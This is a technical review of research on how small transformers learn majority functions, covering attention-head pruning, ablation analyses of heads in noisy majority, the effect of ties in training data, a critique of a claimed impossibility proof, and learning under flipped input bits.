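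A single-head run yields a perfect head 1.7 per cent of the time, while each head in a 64-head model has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being perfect. But the larger model has so many heads that it contains 0.13 perfect ones on average, compared with 0.017 for the single-head run. A large model is therefore a better place to look for a good head, if one can identify it and discard the others.

### Halving the heads

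Fraknói built a training method on that idea. He starts with a model with several heads and trains it until it reaches 95 per cent accuracy on the validation strings. He then switches off the worse half of the heads and continues training. Each time accuracy is back above 95 per cent, he halves the number of heads again, until one is left. Going from 16 heads to one takes four rounds, and most runs completed all four. Accuracy usually dipped only slightly after a halving. Sometimes it dropped sharply after the last one, and in a few runs it never fully recovered.

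He ranked the heads separately by their individual separation accuracy and by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a head adds to every possible group of the others. The Shapley value takes account of heads that are useful only in combination, but the number of groups doubles with every additional head, so he computed it only for the four-head models.

The table gives the share of runs, out of 100 for each setting, in which the finished model answered every test string correctly.

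| Method | 32 dimensions, 16 heads | 8 dimensions, 4 heads | 2 dimensions, 1 head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all heads kept | 34% | 9% | 2% |
| Halving by Shapley value | not run | 19% | – |
| Halving by separation accuracy | 35% | 13% | – |
| All heads but one switched off from the start | 26% | 7% | – |

These figures are for the accuracy of whole models, so they can't be compared with the head-by-head percentages of Zsámboki and colleagues.

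The halved models match or beat ordinary training while ending up with a single head. But with a hundred runs per cell, most of the gaps are small enough to be chance. Fraknói treats 35 and 34 per cent as equal, and chance could also explain halving's lead over switching heads off at the start, 35 against 26 per cent. The rise from 9 to 19 per cent with Shapley values is the only gap larger than chance would readily produce, and it is a borderline case.

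Ordinary training was the more reliable method by a looser standard, accuracy above 98 per cent. With 16 heads, all 100 models met that standard, though only 34 were perfect. With four heads, 72 met it and 9 were perfect. The difference between 98 and 100 per cent can matter a good deal here, because near-ties make up so little of the test set.

### Does training find a different solution?

Adam Elimadi's *What transformers learn when they solve majority* studies plain majority in one-head models, mainly with one-dimensional embeddings. It is a self-published post from February 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Each model computes an attention output at every position, averages these outputs over the string, and passes the average to a linear classifier. Elimadi trained the models on 1,000 strings and repeated each experiment with ten seeds.

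With Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, all ten models trained at length 11 scored 100 per cent at length 301. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one step size to every parameter, the same model did no better than guessing. Larger embeddings raised SGD's accuracy to about 95 per cent at most, but made Adam less reliable. Adam was perfect up to 52 dimensions, while at 1,024 dimensions six of the ten seeds failed.

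Elimadi attributes the gap between the two methods to Adam's adaptive steps. The post lists only one learning rate, 0.01. SGD often needs a different rate from Adam, and very wide models often need a smaller one, so the choice of learning rate may account for part of both results.

Elimadi's central claim is that the learned attention pattern is "categorically different" from the hand-built solution of Merrill and colleagues, which gives every token the same score. In all ten models trained on odd-length strings, the score was about +0.55 between equal digits and about −0.55 between different digits. Each digit therefore gives a matching digit about three times as much attention as a different one.

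A calculation shows the difference. The reported scores imply that the two embeddings are equal in size and opposite in sign, so we can use +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, both as embeddings and as values. Suppose 60 per cent of the digits are 1s.

- Under uniform attention, every position outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, and so does the average over the string.
- Under the learned pattern, the positions that hold a 1 output about 0.64 and those that hold a 0 output about −0.33. The average is 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.25.

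At 80 per cent 1s, the two results are 0.60 and 0.71. Both are zero at half 1s and rise steadily with the share of 1s, so applying a threshold at zero to either one gives the same answer on every string. Training has found a different way to compute the same proportion, with a slightly stronger signal near the boundary.

The averaging step at the end also does much of the counting. If each digit attended only to its own kind, every 1 would output +1 and every 0 would output −1, and the average over the string would again be 0.20. Averaging the embeddings gives the same number, so the model could even do without attention. This helps explain why one dimension was enough for all ten of Elimadi's seeds but for none of the 650 heads in the models of Zsámboki and colleagues. Those models have no averaging step, and they must also ignore the 2s and produce the end marker.

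### Ties in the training data

Elimadi also noticed that models trained on even-length strings generalised poorly. These strings can contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The post treats such ties as outside the definition of majority, but the training data labels them "not more 1s". Five conditions separate the effect of ties from the effects of string length and of how often each answer occurs.

| Training strings | Ties | Split of answers | Mean accuracy at length 100 |
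|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length | 0% | 50/50 | 95.5% |
| Even length | about 22% | 61/39 | 70.9% |
| Even length, no ties | 0% | 50/50 | 95.8% |
| Even length, more ties, answers balanced | 30% | 50/50 | 54.5% |
| Even length, no ties, answers unbalanced | 0% | 35/65 | 95.8% |

The experiment is good evidence that ties cause the drop. Elimadi argues that this happens because a tie does not move training towards the learned attention pattern and has a label that conflicts with that pattern.

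A misplaced threshold would explain the second row more simply. A tie rate of 22 per cent corresponds to strings of length 12. At that length, the model must answer "not more 1s" for six 1s and "more 1s" for seven, so any threshold between 50 and 58.3 per cent fits the training data perfectly. A model with a threshold halfway between these, at 54.2 per cent, would be wrong on random strings of length 100 that contain 51 to 54 1s. It would score 72 per cent, or 70 per cent if the test set left out ties. The reported figure is 70.9 per cent. Accuracy would also keep falling with length, as Elimadi found, because longer random strings are closer to an even split.

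On this reading, the models have learned to compute the proportion but have put the boundary in the wrong place, an error that training on their strings would not have corrected. This does not explain the fourth row, where the accuracy of 54.5 per cent is lower than any threshold in that range would produce and is about what a model would get by always answering "not more 1s".

The tie-free models may have fallen short of 100 per cent because the test strings included ties. About 8 per cent of random strings of length 100 are ties, and Elimadi does not say in the post whether the test set excluded them. A model trained without ties might label them all "more 1s" and score 92 per cent, or label them all "not more 1s" and score 100. An even mix of these two kinds of model would average 96.

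As a control, Elimadi trained the same model on OR, the task of detecting whether a string contains any 1s, and found that even lengths did not hurt performance. But if each digit is chosen by a coin flip, 1,023 of the 1,024 strings of length 10 contain a 1, so a model that always outputs "yes" would pass.

Ties do not seem to prevent learning in general. Kövér and colleagues used strings of an even length, and their larger models, trained on ten times as many examples, still learned majority perfectly at that length.

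### A claimed proof of failure

All these successes appear to contradict Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, who claim to prove that transformers cannot learn majority by gradient descent. Their problem is a different one, because the model has to find out which digits count. They assume the following:

- Each input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is the majority of k of them. The number k grows in proportion to d. The choice of these k bits is random and hidden from the learner.
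- The model can be any differentiable function of its parameters, provided that the gradient of its output grows no faster than a polynomial in d.
- Training uses squared error. The number of examples is at least a certain power of d in one version of the theorem, and exponential in d in the other.
- The learner may ask for the gradient only polynomially many times, and it receives an approximation. Whenever the true gradient differs by more than a small tolerance from the average gradient over all possible choices of k bits, the learner receives that average instead.

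The claimed result is that the expected squared error stays close to 1 or higher. With answers coded as +1 and −1, a model that always outputs zero has an error of exactly 1, so the learner would do essentially no better than that model.

The theorem has no bearing on plain majority or noisy majority. In plain majority every bit counts, so there is only one possible choice of bits. The average gradient is therefore the true gradient, and the approximation loses no information. In noisy majority, the symbols show which digits count.

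Even for a hidden subset, the last assumption removes information that would be available to real gradient descent. Suppose that the majority of 50 bits out of 100 determines the answer. Each of those 50 bits agrees with the answer in about 56 per cent of random strings, and each of the others in 50 per cent. With 10,000 examples the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so counting how often each bit agrees with the answer would reveal the relevant ones. This method would not work for parity over two or more bits, because each bit agrees with the answer exactly half the time. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on this kind of hidden-subset task, including majorities over 50 of 100 bits, and report sensitivity patterns that mirror those of full majority.

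The bound itself also looks too strong, because a fixed function can achieve an error below the claimed minimum without any training. Suppose half the bits count and d is large. The majority of all the bits then agrees with the majority of the hidden half in about 75 per cent of strings. A function that outputs +0.5 or −0.5 according to the overall majority has a squared error of 0.25 when it is right and 2.25 when it is wrong, which averages 0.75.

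The problem seems to be a step that Chen and colleagues adapted from an earlier proof about parity. The step requires that, for a typical input, about half of the possible subsets give each answer. This is true for parity. But if three quarters of the bits in a majority input are +1, any subset of half the bits contains at least as many +1s as −1s, and every subset gives the same answer because Chen and colleagues count ties as +1.

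## How do trained transformers solve noisy majority?

In the trained models that Zsámboki and colleagues examined most closely, about half of the attention heads independently compute roughly the proportion of 1s among the 0s and 1s. The output layer adds up the contributions of all the heads, including those that don't compute this proportion. But nearly all the heads that do compute it perform no better than chance when the rest of the model is switched off.

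The researchers chose this version, with 16 heads and embeddings of 32 numbers, because it almost always reaches near-perfect test accuracy. Each head outputs two numbers, so they could plot its output for each string as a point in a plane. The output layer turns these two numbers into the head's contribution to each symbol's score. The answer depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answer symbols, and the model answers "more 1s" if that difference is positive.

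### Three measures of a head

Separation accuracy is the accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to a head's output, without using the model's own output layer. If the head outputs two numbers, the classifier's decision boundary is a straight line in the plane.

To measure learned accuracy, the researchers keep the output layer, set the outputs of all other heads to zero, and check how often the model still gives the right answer.

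The ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the output layer's weights but is unaffected by constants. It is the probability that a random string with a majority of 1s gets a higher score from the head than a random string without one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers compute it for each answer symbol's score and report the higher value.

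A head can score perfectly on the first and last of these measures and still have a learned accuracy of about 50 per cent. Suppose a model has two heads that each add 10 × (share of 1s − 0.5) to the score difference. Head A also adds a constant 4, and head B subtracts 4.

| String | Head A | Head B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 1s, 155 0s | +4.08 | −3.92 | +0.16 |
| 155 1s, 160 0s | +3.92 | −4.08 | −0.16 |

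The share of 1s in a test string is always between 43 and 57 per cent, so the informative part of each head's contribution never exceeds 0.7 in either direction. That is too small to outweigh the head's constant, which is +4 for head A and −4 for head B. Head A alone therefore always predicts "more 1s" and is right on 49 per cent of the test strings, while head B alone always predicts the other answer and is right on 51 per cent. A threshold at +4 for head A, or −4 for head B, would make either one perfect, so both have a separation accuracy of 100 per cent and an ROC AUC of 1. When the two heads are combined, their constants cancel and the model classifies every string correctly.

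### Good heads that fail alone

In the run that Zsámboki and colleagues describe in most detail, seven of the 16 heads had a separation accuracy of about 98 per cent or more, six were close to chance, and three fell in between. Two other runs had eight and five heads at 98 per cent or more. A head with 98 per cent accuracy could still get every tie wrong, since ties make up 2 per cent of the test set.

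By contrast, all but one of the single heads had a learned accuracy of 50 per cent, and only two pairs exceeded 80 per cent. The model needed all 16 heads for perfect learned accuracy, although groups of three or four had nearly perfect separation accuracy. The ROC AUC was almost as high as the separation accuracy, which suggests the output layer reads most of the good heads in a useful direction but adds large constants, as in the two-head example.

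Setting heads to zero may exaggerate the importance of these constants. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and the variation around it. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation replaces the output with its average and so removes only the variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cautions that zeroing a head can badly damage a model even if the head's output does not depend on the input. In the two-head example, replacing head B with its average of −4 would leave head A right on every string. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a variant that optimises the replacement constant. Zsámboki and colleagues report results only for zeroing, so their low figures show that the constants rarely cancel within a small group of heads, but the full model may still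 use those heads.

The pattern also varies between runs. Fraknói plotted learned accuracy for three runs of the same size. In one, five heads scored at least 85 per cent alone, and one of them scored 100. In another, two heads that scored 58 and 51 per cent alone reached 98 per cent together. In the third, no head scored above 52 per cent alone. Fraknói concluded that the output layer probably relies on a few heads, but the later paper concludes that the model does not learn to use its good heads directly. The later paper's plots for additional seeds are too coarse to settle this. Judging by the labels, each plot uses only 16 test strings, so each string changes the accuracy by about six percentage points.

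### What the good heads attend to

The attention ratios w01 (a 0 relative to a 1) and w02 (a 0 relative to a 2) distinguish most of the good heads from the bad ones. In the detailed run, all seven successful heads had w01 between 0.93 and 1.26 and w02 above 15. They gave 0s and 1s nearly equal attention and largely ignored the 2s. Here are six of the 16 heads, which the researchers number from 0:

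| Head | Separation accuracy | w01 | w02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 1.05 | 29 |
| 11 | 98% | 1.26 | 1,476 |
| 3 | 96% | 6.32 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 53% | 70 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 51% | 4,898 | 4,113 |
| 4 | 49% | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Zsámboki and colleagues describe two ways heads fail. Head 1 gives each 0 almost 5,000 times the attention of a 1, so a single 0 outweighs all the 1s in any string of the dataset. Its outputs are almost identical, and the only clear exceptions are for 73 training strings with no 0s. Head 2 gives a 2 about twice the attention of a 0, so its output varies with the number of 2s, which is irrelevant to the answer.

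Head 3 doesn't fit the pattern. It attends more to 2s than to 0s, and six times as much to 0s as to 1s, yet it separates 96 per cent of the test strings.

### Changing the attention by hand

A correlation between attention ratios and accuracy could have another cause, such as the values a head assigns to the digits, so the researchers changed only the attention weights of trained heads.

1. They took the attention weights at the equals sign and set all of them to zero except those on 0s, 1s and 2s.
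2. They set the weight on the 2s to zero as well, varied w01 from about 0.001 to 1,000, and measured each head's separation accuracy. All the heads were nearly perfect when w01 was between about 0.1 and 10. Beyond that range, average accuracy dropped sharply and the heads differed more from one another.
3. They set w01 to 1, restored some attention to the 2s, and varied w02 from about 0.01 to 10,000. The less attention the 2s received, the higher the accuracy and the smaller the differences between heads.

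These interventions are the strongest evidence in the paper. A head that had failed could separate the strings once its attention changed, so its values had not caused the failure. Nearly equal weights are not necessary either, even though training produced them in every successful head of the detailed run. Fraknói makes the same point about his own narrower version of the experiment.

Zsámboki and colleagues call the effect of the 2s huge, while Fraknói writes that the difference is not huge. The plots suggest a moderate effect, since with w01 at 1, average accuracy stayed above 80 per cent even when each 2 had a hundred times the weight of a 0.

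Separation accuracy always involves a newly fitted line, so the interventions show what a head's output can contain but not what the model's own output layer would do with the altered heads. Neither work reports testing this by changing the attention inside the complete model and recording its answers.

### Why a wide range of ratios works

Once a head ignores the 2s, its output is a weighted average of two points in the plane, the value v₀ of a 0 and the value v₁ of a 1. With n₀ 0s and n₁ 1s, the output is

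(w01 × n₀ × v₀ + n₁ × v₁) / (w01 × n₀ + n₁) = v₀ + s × (v₁ − v₀), where s = n₁ / (n₁ + w01 × n₀).

The output therefore lies on the straight segment from v₀ to v₁, and s gives its position along the segment, from 0 to 1. As in Fraknói's hand-built head, extra 1s and extra 0s push the output in opposite directions. In a tie, the counts cancel and s = 1/(1 + w01). A cut just beyond this point separates the two classes perfectly as long as v₀ and v₁ differ, and their geometry doesn't otherwise matter. The tie point is in the middle of the segment when attention is equal, and one eleventh of the way along when w01 = 10.

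In exact arithmetic, then, any positive w01 would do. Extreme ratios cause trouble because they squeeze all the test strings into a tiny part of the segment:

| w01 | Position of a tie (s) | Part of the segment that the test strings occupy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.56% |
| 4,898 (head 1) | 0.0002 | 0.01% |

Ratios below 1 have the same effect at the other end of the segment. A classifier needs very large weights to separate points this close together, and the method used to fit the separating line slightly penalises large weights. Head 1 keeps the information about the majority but compresses it so much that neither the fitted line nor an output layer with weights of ordinary size can use it.

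The same geometry may explain head 3. If a head attends to the 2s, its output lies inside a triangle whose corners are v₀, v₁ and the value v₂ of a 2. The outputs for tied strings all lie on the straight line from the tie point on the opposite side to v₂, and more 2s move them closer to v₂. Strings with more 1s lie on one side of this line and strings with more 0s on the other. A head with two-dimensional output can thus separate the classes while attending heavily to the 2s, as long as the three values do not lie on one line. Heavy attention to the 2s still does harm, because it compresses the outputs towards v₂.

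A head whose output is a single number must either ignore the 2s or give them a value at the tie point. The preference for high w02 may therefore be stronger in smaller heads than in these.

The start marker and the equals sign contribute less to a head's output in longer strings, because softmax divides by the total weight, which grows with length. Zsámboki and colleagues leave both out of this analysis, treating their contribution as constant because each occurs exactly once. Suppose a head with a single output number gives 0s and the start marker the value 0 and 1s the value 1, and gives the start marker ten times the weight of a digit. Twelve 1s and ten 0s produce an output of 12/32, or 0.375, while a tie at 175 each produces 175/360, or 0.486, so no single threshold can classify both correctly. A head with two output numbers can cancel one such disturbance exactly but generally not two,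 so ignoring the 2s can help after all.

### Before and during training

The researchers also measured the separation accuracy of 10,000 heads with random parameters. Many did reasonably well, and 1.3 per cent were perfect. The triangle suggests that this is because moderate random attention scores give all the digits roughly similar weights, and three random values in a plane almost never lie on one line. High separation accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that training has built a counting mechanism.

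Early in training, very good heads can become very bad, and vice versa. After around 50 passes through the data, the heads settle into two groups, one close to perfect and the other close to chance. The output layer's weights on the heads barely change during this time, so the model does not gradually come to rely more on the good heads.

### Ensemble or division of labour?

The paper's central question is whether the heads all solve the same subtask, forming a "pseudo-ensemble", or solve different subtasks. In the second case, one head might measure the 0s and another the 1s. The output layer could then separate the classes by comparing the two measurements, which neither head could do alone.

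Zsámboki and colleagues looked for this by comparing pairs of heads with single heads. A pair was rarely much better than its better member, and many single heads were already close to perfect. That favours the ensemble, at least for the counting part of the task.

Some pairs of heads seem to compute the majority jointly. Heads 2 and 4 of the detailed run score 53 and 49 per cent alone but 86 per cent together. Head 2 spreads its attention over 0s and 2s, with little on 1s, while head 4 puts almost none on 0s. If head 4 compares 1s with 2s, the two outputs together show whether 0s or 1s are more common relative to the 2s, and hence which are more common overall. In one of Fraknói's runs, two heads that were at chance level alone reached 98 per cent as a pair. Six other heads in the same model were nearly perfect on their own, so the pair wasn't necessary, and the experiment doesn't show whether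 the model's output layer used it.

The researchers also tried to predict a model's accuracy from the separation accuracies of its heads. They averaged these accuracies, weighting each head by its influence on the choice of answer. They measured that influence as the length of the difference between the head's output weights for the two answer symbols. Across checkpoints from four training runs, taken between the 10th and the 100th pass through the data, the weighted average had a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy of the whole model. The researchers read this as evidence that the model works as a proper ensemble.

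The correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the plot has far fewer independent observations than points. Head quality and model accuracy may also both improve during training without one causing the other. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation, and much of the rest could depend on how the heads combine. The weighted average stayed between about 76 and 90 per cent, while the best models were close to 100. Models can exceed the average because a failed head whose output hardly varies adds little more than a constant, which the other heads and the output layer can offset.

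A direct test would repair or remove single heads in a trained model and check whether its accuracy changes as the ensemble explanation predicts. Fraknói's halving experiments come close to this, but he continued training after each cut, so the remaining heads could adapt.

The model's design also favours a simple explanation, because with a single layer the heads' contributions to each score add up. In deeper models they may not. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes heads that have the same attention pattern on average but differ considerably on individual sequences, and whose effects do not add. In that case, similar average patterns would be poor evidence that the heads act as an ensemble.

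Other work suggests that how heads divide the work depends heavily on the number of heads relative to the number of subtasks. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a model solving several regression tasks at once, with two heads available for each, used a separate pair of heads for every task. With fewer heads, some worked on more than one task. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that a multiplication model with three heads used a different one for each of three subtasks, but that with more heads, several did the same subtask. Noisy majority has only one difficult subtask, so sixteen heads would be expected to duplicate each other on it. The result may therefore reflect this combination of task and model more than attention in general.

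The stage of training may also matter. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) found that heads all concentrate on the most important positions at first and specialise in different patterns later. In noisy majority, learning a second pattern may not help.

The nearest parallel to the ensemble result is in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), which compares two decision tasks. On the task that needs only a linear rule, heads in the first layer contribute directly to the decision, and the paper proposes that they vote. On the other task, the first layer contributes little to the decision directly, and the computation appears to pass through a second layer. By contrast, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes heads in several layers of the language model Claude Haiku that cooperate to estimate a character count.

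Zsámboki and colleagues studied individual heads in one architecture and a few seeds. In their February 2025 preprint, they promised to release the code on publication, so other researchers could not simply rerun the analysis with more seeds or fewer heads. More seeds would be particularly useful because learned accuracy varied so much between the runs in the paper and the thesis.

### The role of the end marker

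Zsámboki and colleagues attribute the large constants in good heads to the model's other task, producing the end marker after the answer, which uses the same output weights.

The researchers plotted each head's contributions to the scores of the two answer symbols and the end marker. Within each head, the order of the three contributions was nearly fixed, and most heads favoured one answer over the other. When the model moved from the equals sign to the answer symbol, the contributions shifted towards the end marker. Predicting the end marker is much easier than counting. In five runs with 80 heads in total, 46 per cent of single heads and half of all pairs did it perfectly with the other heads switched off. According to the researchers, the constants balance the requirements of the two tasks, which is also why the output layer can't simply rely on the best counting heads.

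The end marker gives a good reason for constants that favour both answers over the end marker, or the reverse. It is less clear why it should make a head favour "more 1s" over "not more 1s". A head could add the same constant to both answer scores, and the end marker could still score below the answers at the equals sign and above them after the answer.

A simpler explanation is that little in training removes these preferences. The loss depends on the total score, so it stays the same if head A's constant rises by 4 and head B's falls by 4. Preferences from the random initialization could therefore survive as long as they cancel across the model, which is consistent with the small change in the output weights during training. Training a model to give only the answer, with no end marker, could distinguish the two explanations. The preferences should largely disappear if the end marker causes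 them, but remain if they are left over from the initialization. Zsámboki and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

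## What happens when the input digits are corrupted?

When some digits in the training strings are wrong, a transformer tends to learn the rule that best predicts the answers from the corrupted strings. When the task is to find the majority of an odd number of digits, this is the majority rule itself, so the model also answers correctly on clean strings. For most other rules, a different rule predicts better once the corruption is heavy enough. A model can then score close to the maximum on corrupted strings and still get many clean ones wrong.

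Peters and colleagues (ICLR 2026) flip each bit of the training strings with probability p but keep the answers for the original strings. They then test the trained models on uncorrupted strings.

The reverse case, in which a model trains on clean strings and is then tested on flipped ones, is easier to analyse. If each digit flips with probability p, the correct answer changes with probability at most p times the rule's average sensitivity, which is the average number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The majority of five digits has an average sensitivity of 1.875, so a flip rate of 10 per cent changes at most 19 per cent of its answers. No such guarantee exists for a model trained only on flipped strings.

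### The best predictor

For each observed string, the best predictor under input noise gives the answer that is more likely to be correct. Because all clean strings are equally likely and 0s flip as often as 1s, we can find this answer by flipping each digit of the observed string with probability p and seeing which answer the true rule gives more often.

Suppose each digit of a random three-digit binary string is flipped independently with probability 0.1, and a model must predict the original majority from the resulting string. If we observe 111, the original had a majority of 1s unless at least two digits flipped, so "more 1s" is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If we observe 110, "more 1s" is right 82.8 per cent of the time. A quarter of all strings are unanimous and the rest are split two to one, so the overall accuracy is 0.25 × 97.2 + 0.75 × 82.8 = 86.4 per cent. The majority of the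 observed digits is the best predictor, so no model can beat 86.4 per cent on flipped strings.

If three digits each flip independently with probability p = 0.1, the parity of the visible digits matches the original parity when no digits flipped (72.9 per cent) or exactly two did (2.7 per cent). The visible parity is the best prediction of the original parity, with an accuracy of 75.6 per cent.

When the rule is "all three digits are 1" and each digit is flipped with probability 0.25, an observed 111 was originally 111 with probability 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. Every other observed string is even less likely to have come from 111, so the best predictor always answers "no". It is right on 87.5 per cent of flipped strings, while the true rule is right on 85.5 per cent. A perfect learner of the noisy data therefore learns the wrong rule. It is also right on 87.5 per cent of clean strings,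 but it fails on 111, the only string for which the answer is "yes".

In the third case, the true rule is again the best predictor if p is below 20.6 per cent, because an observed 111 is then more likely than not to be intact. By the same argument, if all the digits relevant to a rule are intact more than half the time, the observed string is the best guess at the original, and no predictor does better than the true rule. This holds for flip rates up to 12.9 per cent with five relevant digits and up to 9.4 per cent with seven. At higher rates, whether the true rule is still the best predictor depends on the rule.

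### Rules that remain their own best predictors

Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, call a function self-predicting if it is its own best predictor. They prove that parity, and majority over an odd number of digits, are self-predicting at every flip rate below one half.

The parity of k digits stays the same when an even number of them are flipped. This happens with probability ½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)^k), which is always above one half but very close to it when k is large.

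The case of majority is less obvious. An observed 110 has three neighbours that differ in one digit, and two of them, 100 and 010, have the opposite majority. Weinberger and Shayevitz point out that a proof therefore can't look only at the nearest strings. Their argument uses symmetry instead:

1. Compare 110 with its mirror image, 001. Only the number of 1s matters, so 001 is equivalent to 100, and changing a 0 in 100 to a 1 gives 110. An extra observed 1 never makes an original majority of 1s less likely. Such a majority is therefore at least as likely given 110 as given 001.
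2. Swapping all 0s and 1s swaps the answers. An original majority of 1s given 110 is exactly as likely as an original majority of 0s given 001, so the two probabilities in step 1 add up to 1.
3. The larger of two probabilities that add up to 1 is at least one half, so "more 1s" is the best answer for 110.

The argument works for any odd number of digits but fails for even numbers, because ties break the symmetry in step 2. Peters and colleagues give ties to the 1s, so 11 of the 16 strings of four digits have the answer "1". At p = 0.32, a flip rate they use, an observed string with a single 1 originally had at least two 1s in 54 per cent of cases, so the best predictor answers "0" only for 0000. It scores 70.2 per cent on flipped strings, against 68.0 per cent for the true rule, but gets a quarter of clean strings wrong.

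Weinberger and Shayevitz show that the share of all functions that are self-predicting shrinks doubly exponentially as the number of digits n grows, if the flip rate stays a fixed factor above 1/n. Majority and parity, the two functions researchers most often use to test transformers, are therefore unusually favourable choices for a test with input noise.

Some kinds of input noise make majority hard to learn. In *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) allow the clean digits to depend on each other and give each digit its own unknown flip rate. They prove that when the rule is a majority over a hidden half of the digits, any list of candidate rules guaranteed to include an accurate one must grow exponentially with the length of the string.

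### Transformers and LSTMs on sparse majorities

Peters and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks (LSTMs) to find the majority of 5 relevant digits in strings of 20, 5 in strings of 40 and 3 in strings of 50. Each training set had 2,000 strings. For every task and flip rate, they trained 300 models of each architecture with random initial weights and settings. They drew the settings from ranges in which at least 70 per cent of models learned the rule from clean strings, so a failure on flipped strings would not simply mean that the models were too small.

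The transformers' accuracy was close to the theoretical maximum at each flip rate. LSTMs also learned the rule reliably from clean data, but even at modest flip rates, the best of the 300 LSTMs did worse than the median transformer.

These majority scores were measured on validation strings with flipped digits, where large differences between rules produce only small differences in score. At p = 0.3, the best possible score for a majority of five is 64.6 per cent. A model that gave the wrong answer for five of the 20 patterns split three to two would still score 62.0 per cent, although it would be right on only 84 per cent of clean strings.

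Peters and colleagues trained models on 5,000 strings to compute the parity of 4 digits among 20, and counted a run as successful if it reached 95 per cent accuracy on clean strings. Most runs either learned parity or failed completely. Both architectures often failed, but transformers succeeded more often than LSTMs, which hardly ever succeeded once any digits were flipped.

The transformers' advantage almost disappeared on a majority of 4 digits among 30, where the best predictor differs from the true rule at high flip rates. At p = 0.32, none of the models came close to the true rule.

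### Random rules

Peters and colleagues then generated 3,200 random rules, each depending on five to seven of ten digits. They trained a transformer on 5,000 strings for each rule, at flip rates from 0 to 30 per cent. The models came close to the best possible accuracy on flipped strings and showed little overfitting. The models learned the true rule only when its accuracy on flipped strings and its average sensitivity were both close to those of the best predictor. Below a flip rate of about 10 per cent, the true rule and the best predictor were usually identical, as the calculation for intact strings predicts.

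Experiments on odd majorities alone would have missed this failure. On those tasks, the best predictor of the noisy data gives the same answer as the clean rule on every string, so even a perfect score can't show which one a model would follow when they conflict. Adding parity makes the test harder but doesn't solve this problem, because parity is self-predicting too. A majority of four digits at a high flip rate would have revealed the difference.

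Peters and colleagues also calculated how noise changes the complexity of the best predictor. For a random rule on many digits, flipping one digit changes the answer half the time. At p = 0.25, their formula gives a figure of only about 30 per cent for the best predictor. The formula is an approximation for long strings, but they checked several million random rules on five to eight digits and found none whose best predictor was more sensitive than the rule itself.

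### Steering models into a simpler wrong rule

Several studies have found that transformers tend to learn simpler functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Simplicity is usually measured by low sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that this bias is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs. Kövér and colleagues found the bias in transformers with random weights and observed that it persists after training.

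Peters and colleagues argue that this bias helps transformers on odd majorities but hurts them when the best predictor is simpler than the true rule. On random rules, however, the best predictor is usually more accurate than the true rule on flipped strings, so a model could learn it for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, the researchers searched for a "trap", a rule with a simpler alternative that is almost equally accurate on flipped strings.

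The trap they chose has 14 digits, of which eight matter, and a flip rate of 20 per cent. The correct answer is "yes" if exactly three or four of the eight digits are 1s. The probabilities follow from the definition:

| 1s observed among the eight digits | Chance that the correct answer is "yes" | True rule | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | no | no |
| 1 | 34% | no | no |
| 2 | 52% | **no** | **yes** |
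| 3 | 64% | yes | yes |
| 4 | 59% | yes | yes |
| 5 | 42% | no | no |
| 6 or more | 24% or less | no | no |

The true rule and the best predictor disagree only on strings with two 1s. On flipped strings, the true rule scores 62.0 per cent and the best predictor 62.4 per cent. On clean strings, the best predictor is wrong 11 per cent of the time. The true rule has an average sensitivity of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for the best predictor.

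The transformers moved towards the best predictor, although a few runs ended noticeably closer to the true rule. The LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training strings.

Peters and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the model's estimated average sensitivity from the training loss, to favour sensitive functions. With this penalty on low sensitivity, most transformers came much closer to the true rule. (Their abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula in the paper penalises low sensitivity, as the argument requires.) The penalty worked only within a narrow range of strengths and had little effect on the four-digit majority task, where the best predictor is clearly more accurate than the true rule.

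### Is simplicity bias the cause?

Simplicity bias could plausibly explain the difference between transformers and LSTMs on odd majorities. When only five digits in a string of 20 are relevant, a network can use the other 15 to memorise examples that look wrong. A model that tends towards simple functions is less likely to do so.

It is less clear that the bias causes the failures. Any learner that fits the flipped data well enough will arrive at the best predictor, whether that is simple or complex. A good learner with no preference for simplicity should also score near the optimum on random rules, as the transformers do. The paper's conclusion that transformers are "particularly ineffective" under input noise is also hard to reconcile with its comparisons, in which LSTMs do no better and often much worse.

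The trap reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because the simpler rule is still slightly more accurate. About 1,100 of the 10,000 training strings have two 1s among the relevant digits, and the expected share of "yes" answers among them is 52 per cent, with a sampling error of 1.5 percentage points. An unbiased learner that estimated this share accurately would choose the wrong rule on most random samples. Peters and colleagues strengthened their case by picking a dataset on which the simpler rule's advantage was small, but the LSTMs overfitted, so their results can't show what an unbiased learner would have done.

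The penalty experiment has a similar limitation. When the evidence is split 52 to 48, rewarding sensitivity can shift the model towards the true rule whether or not it had a simplicity bias before.

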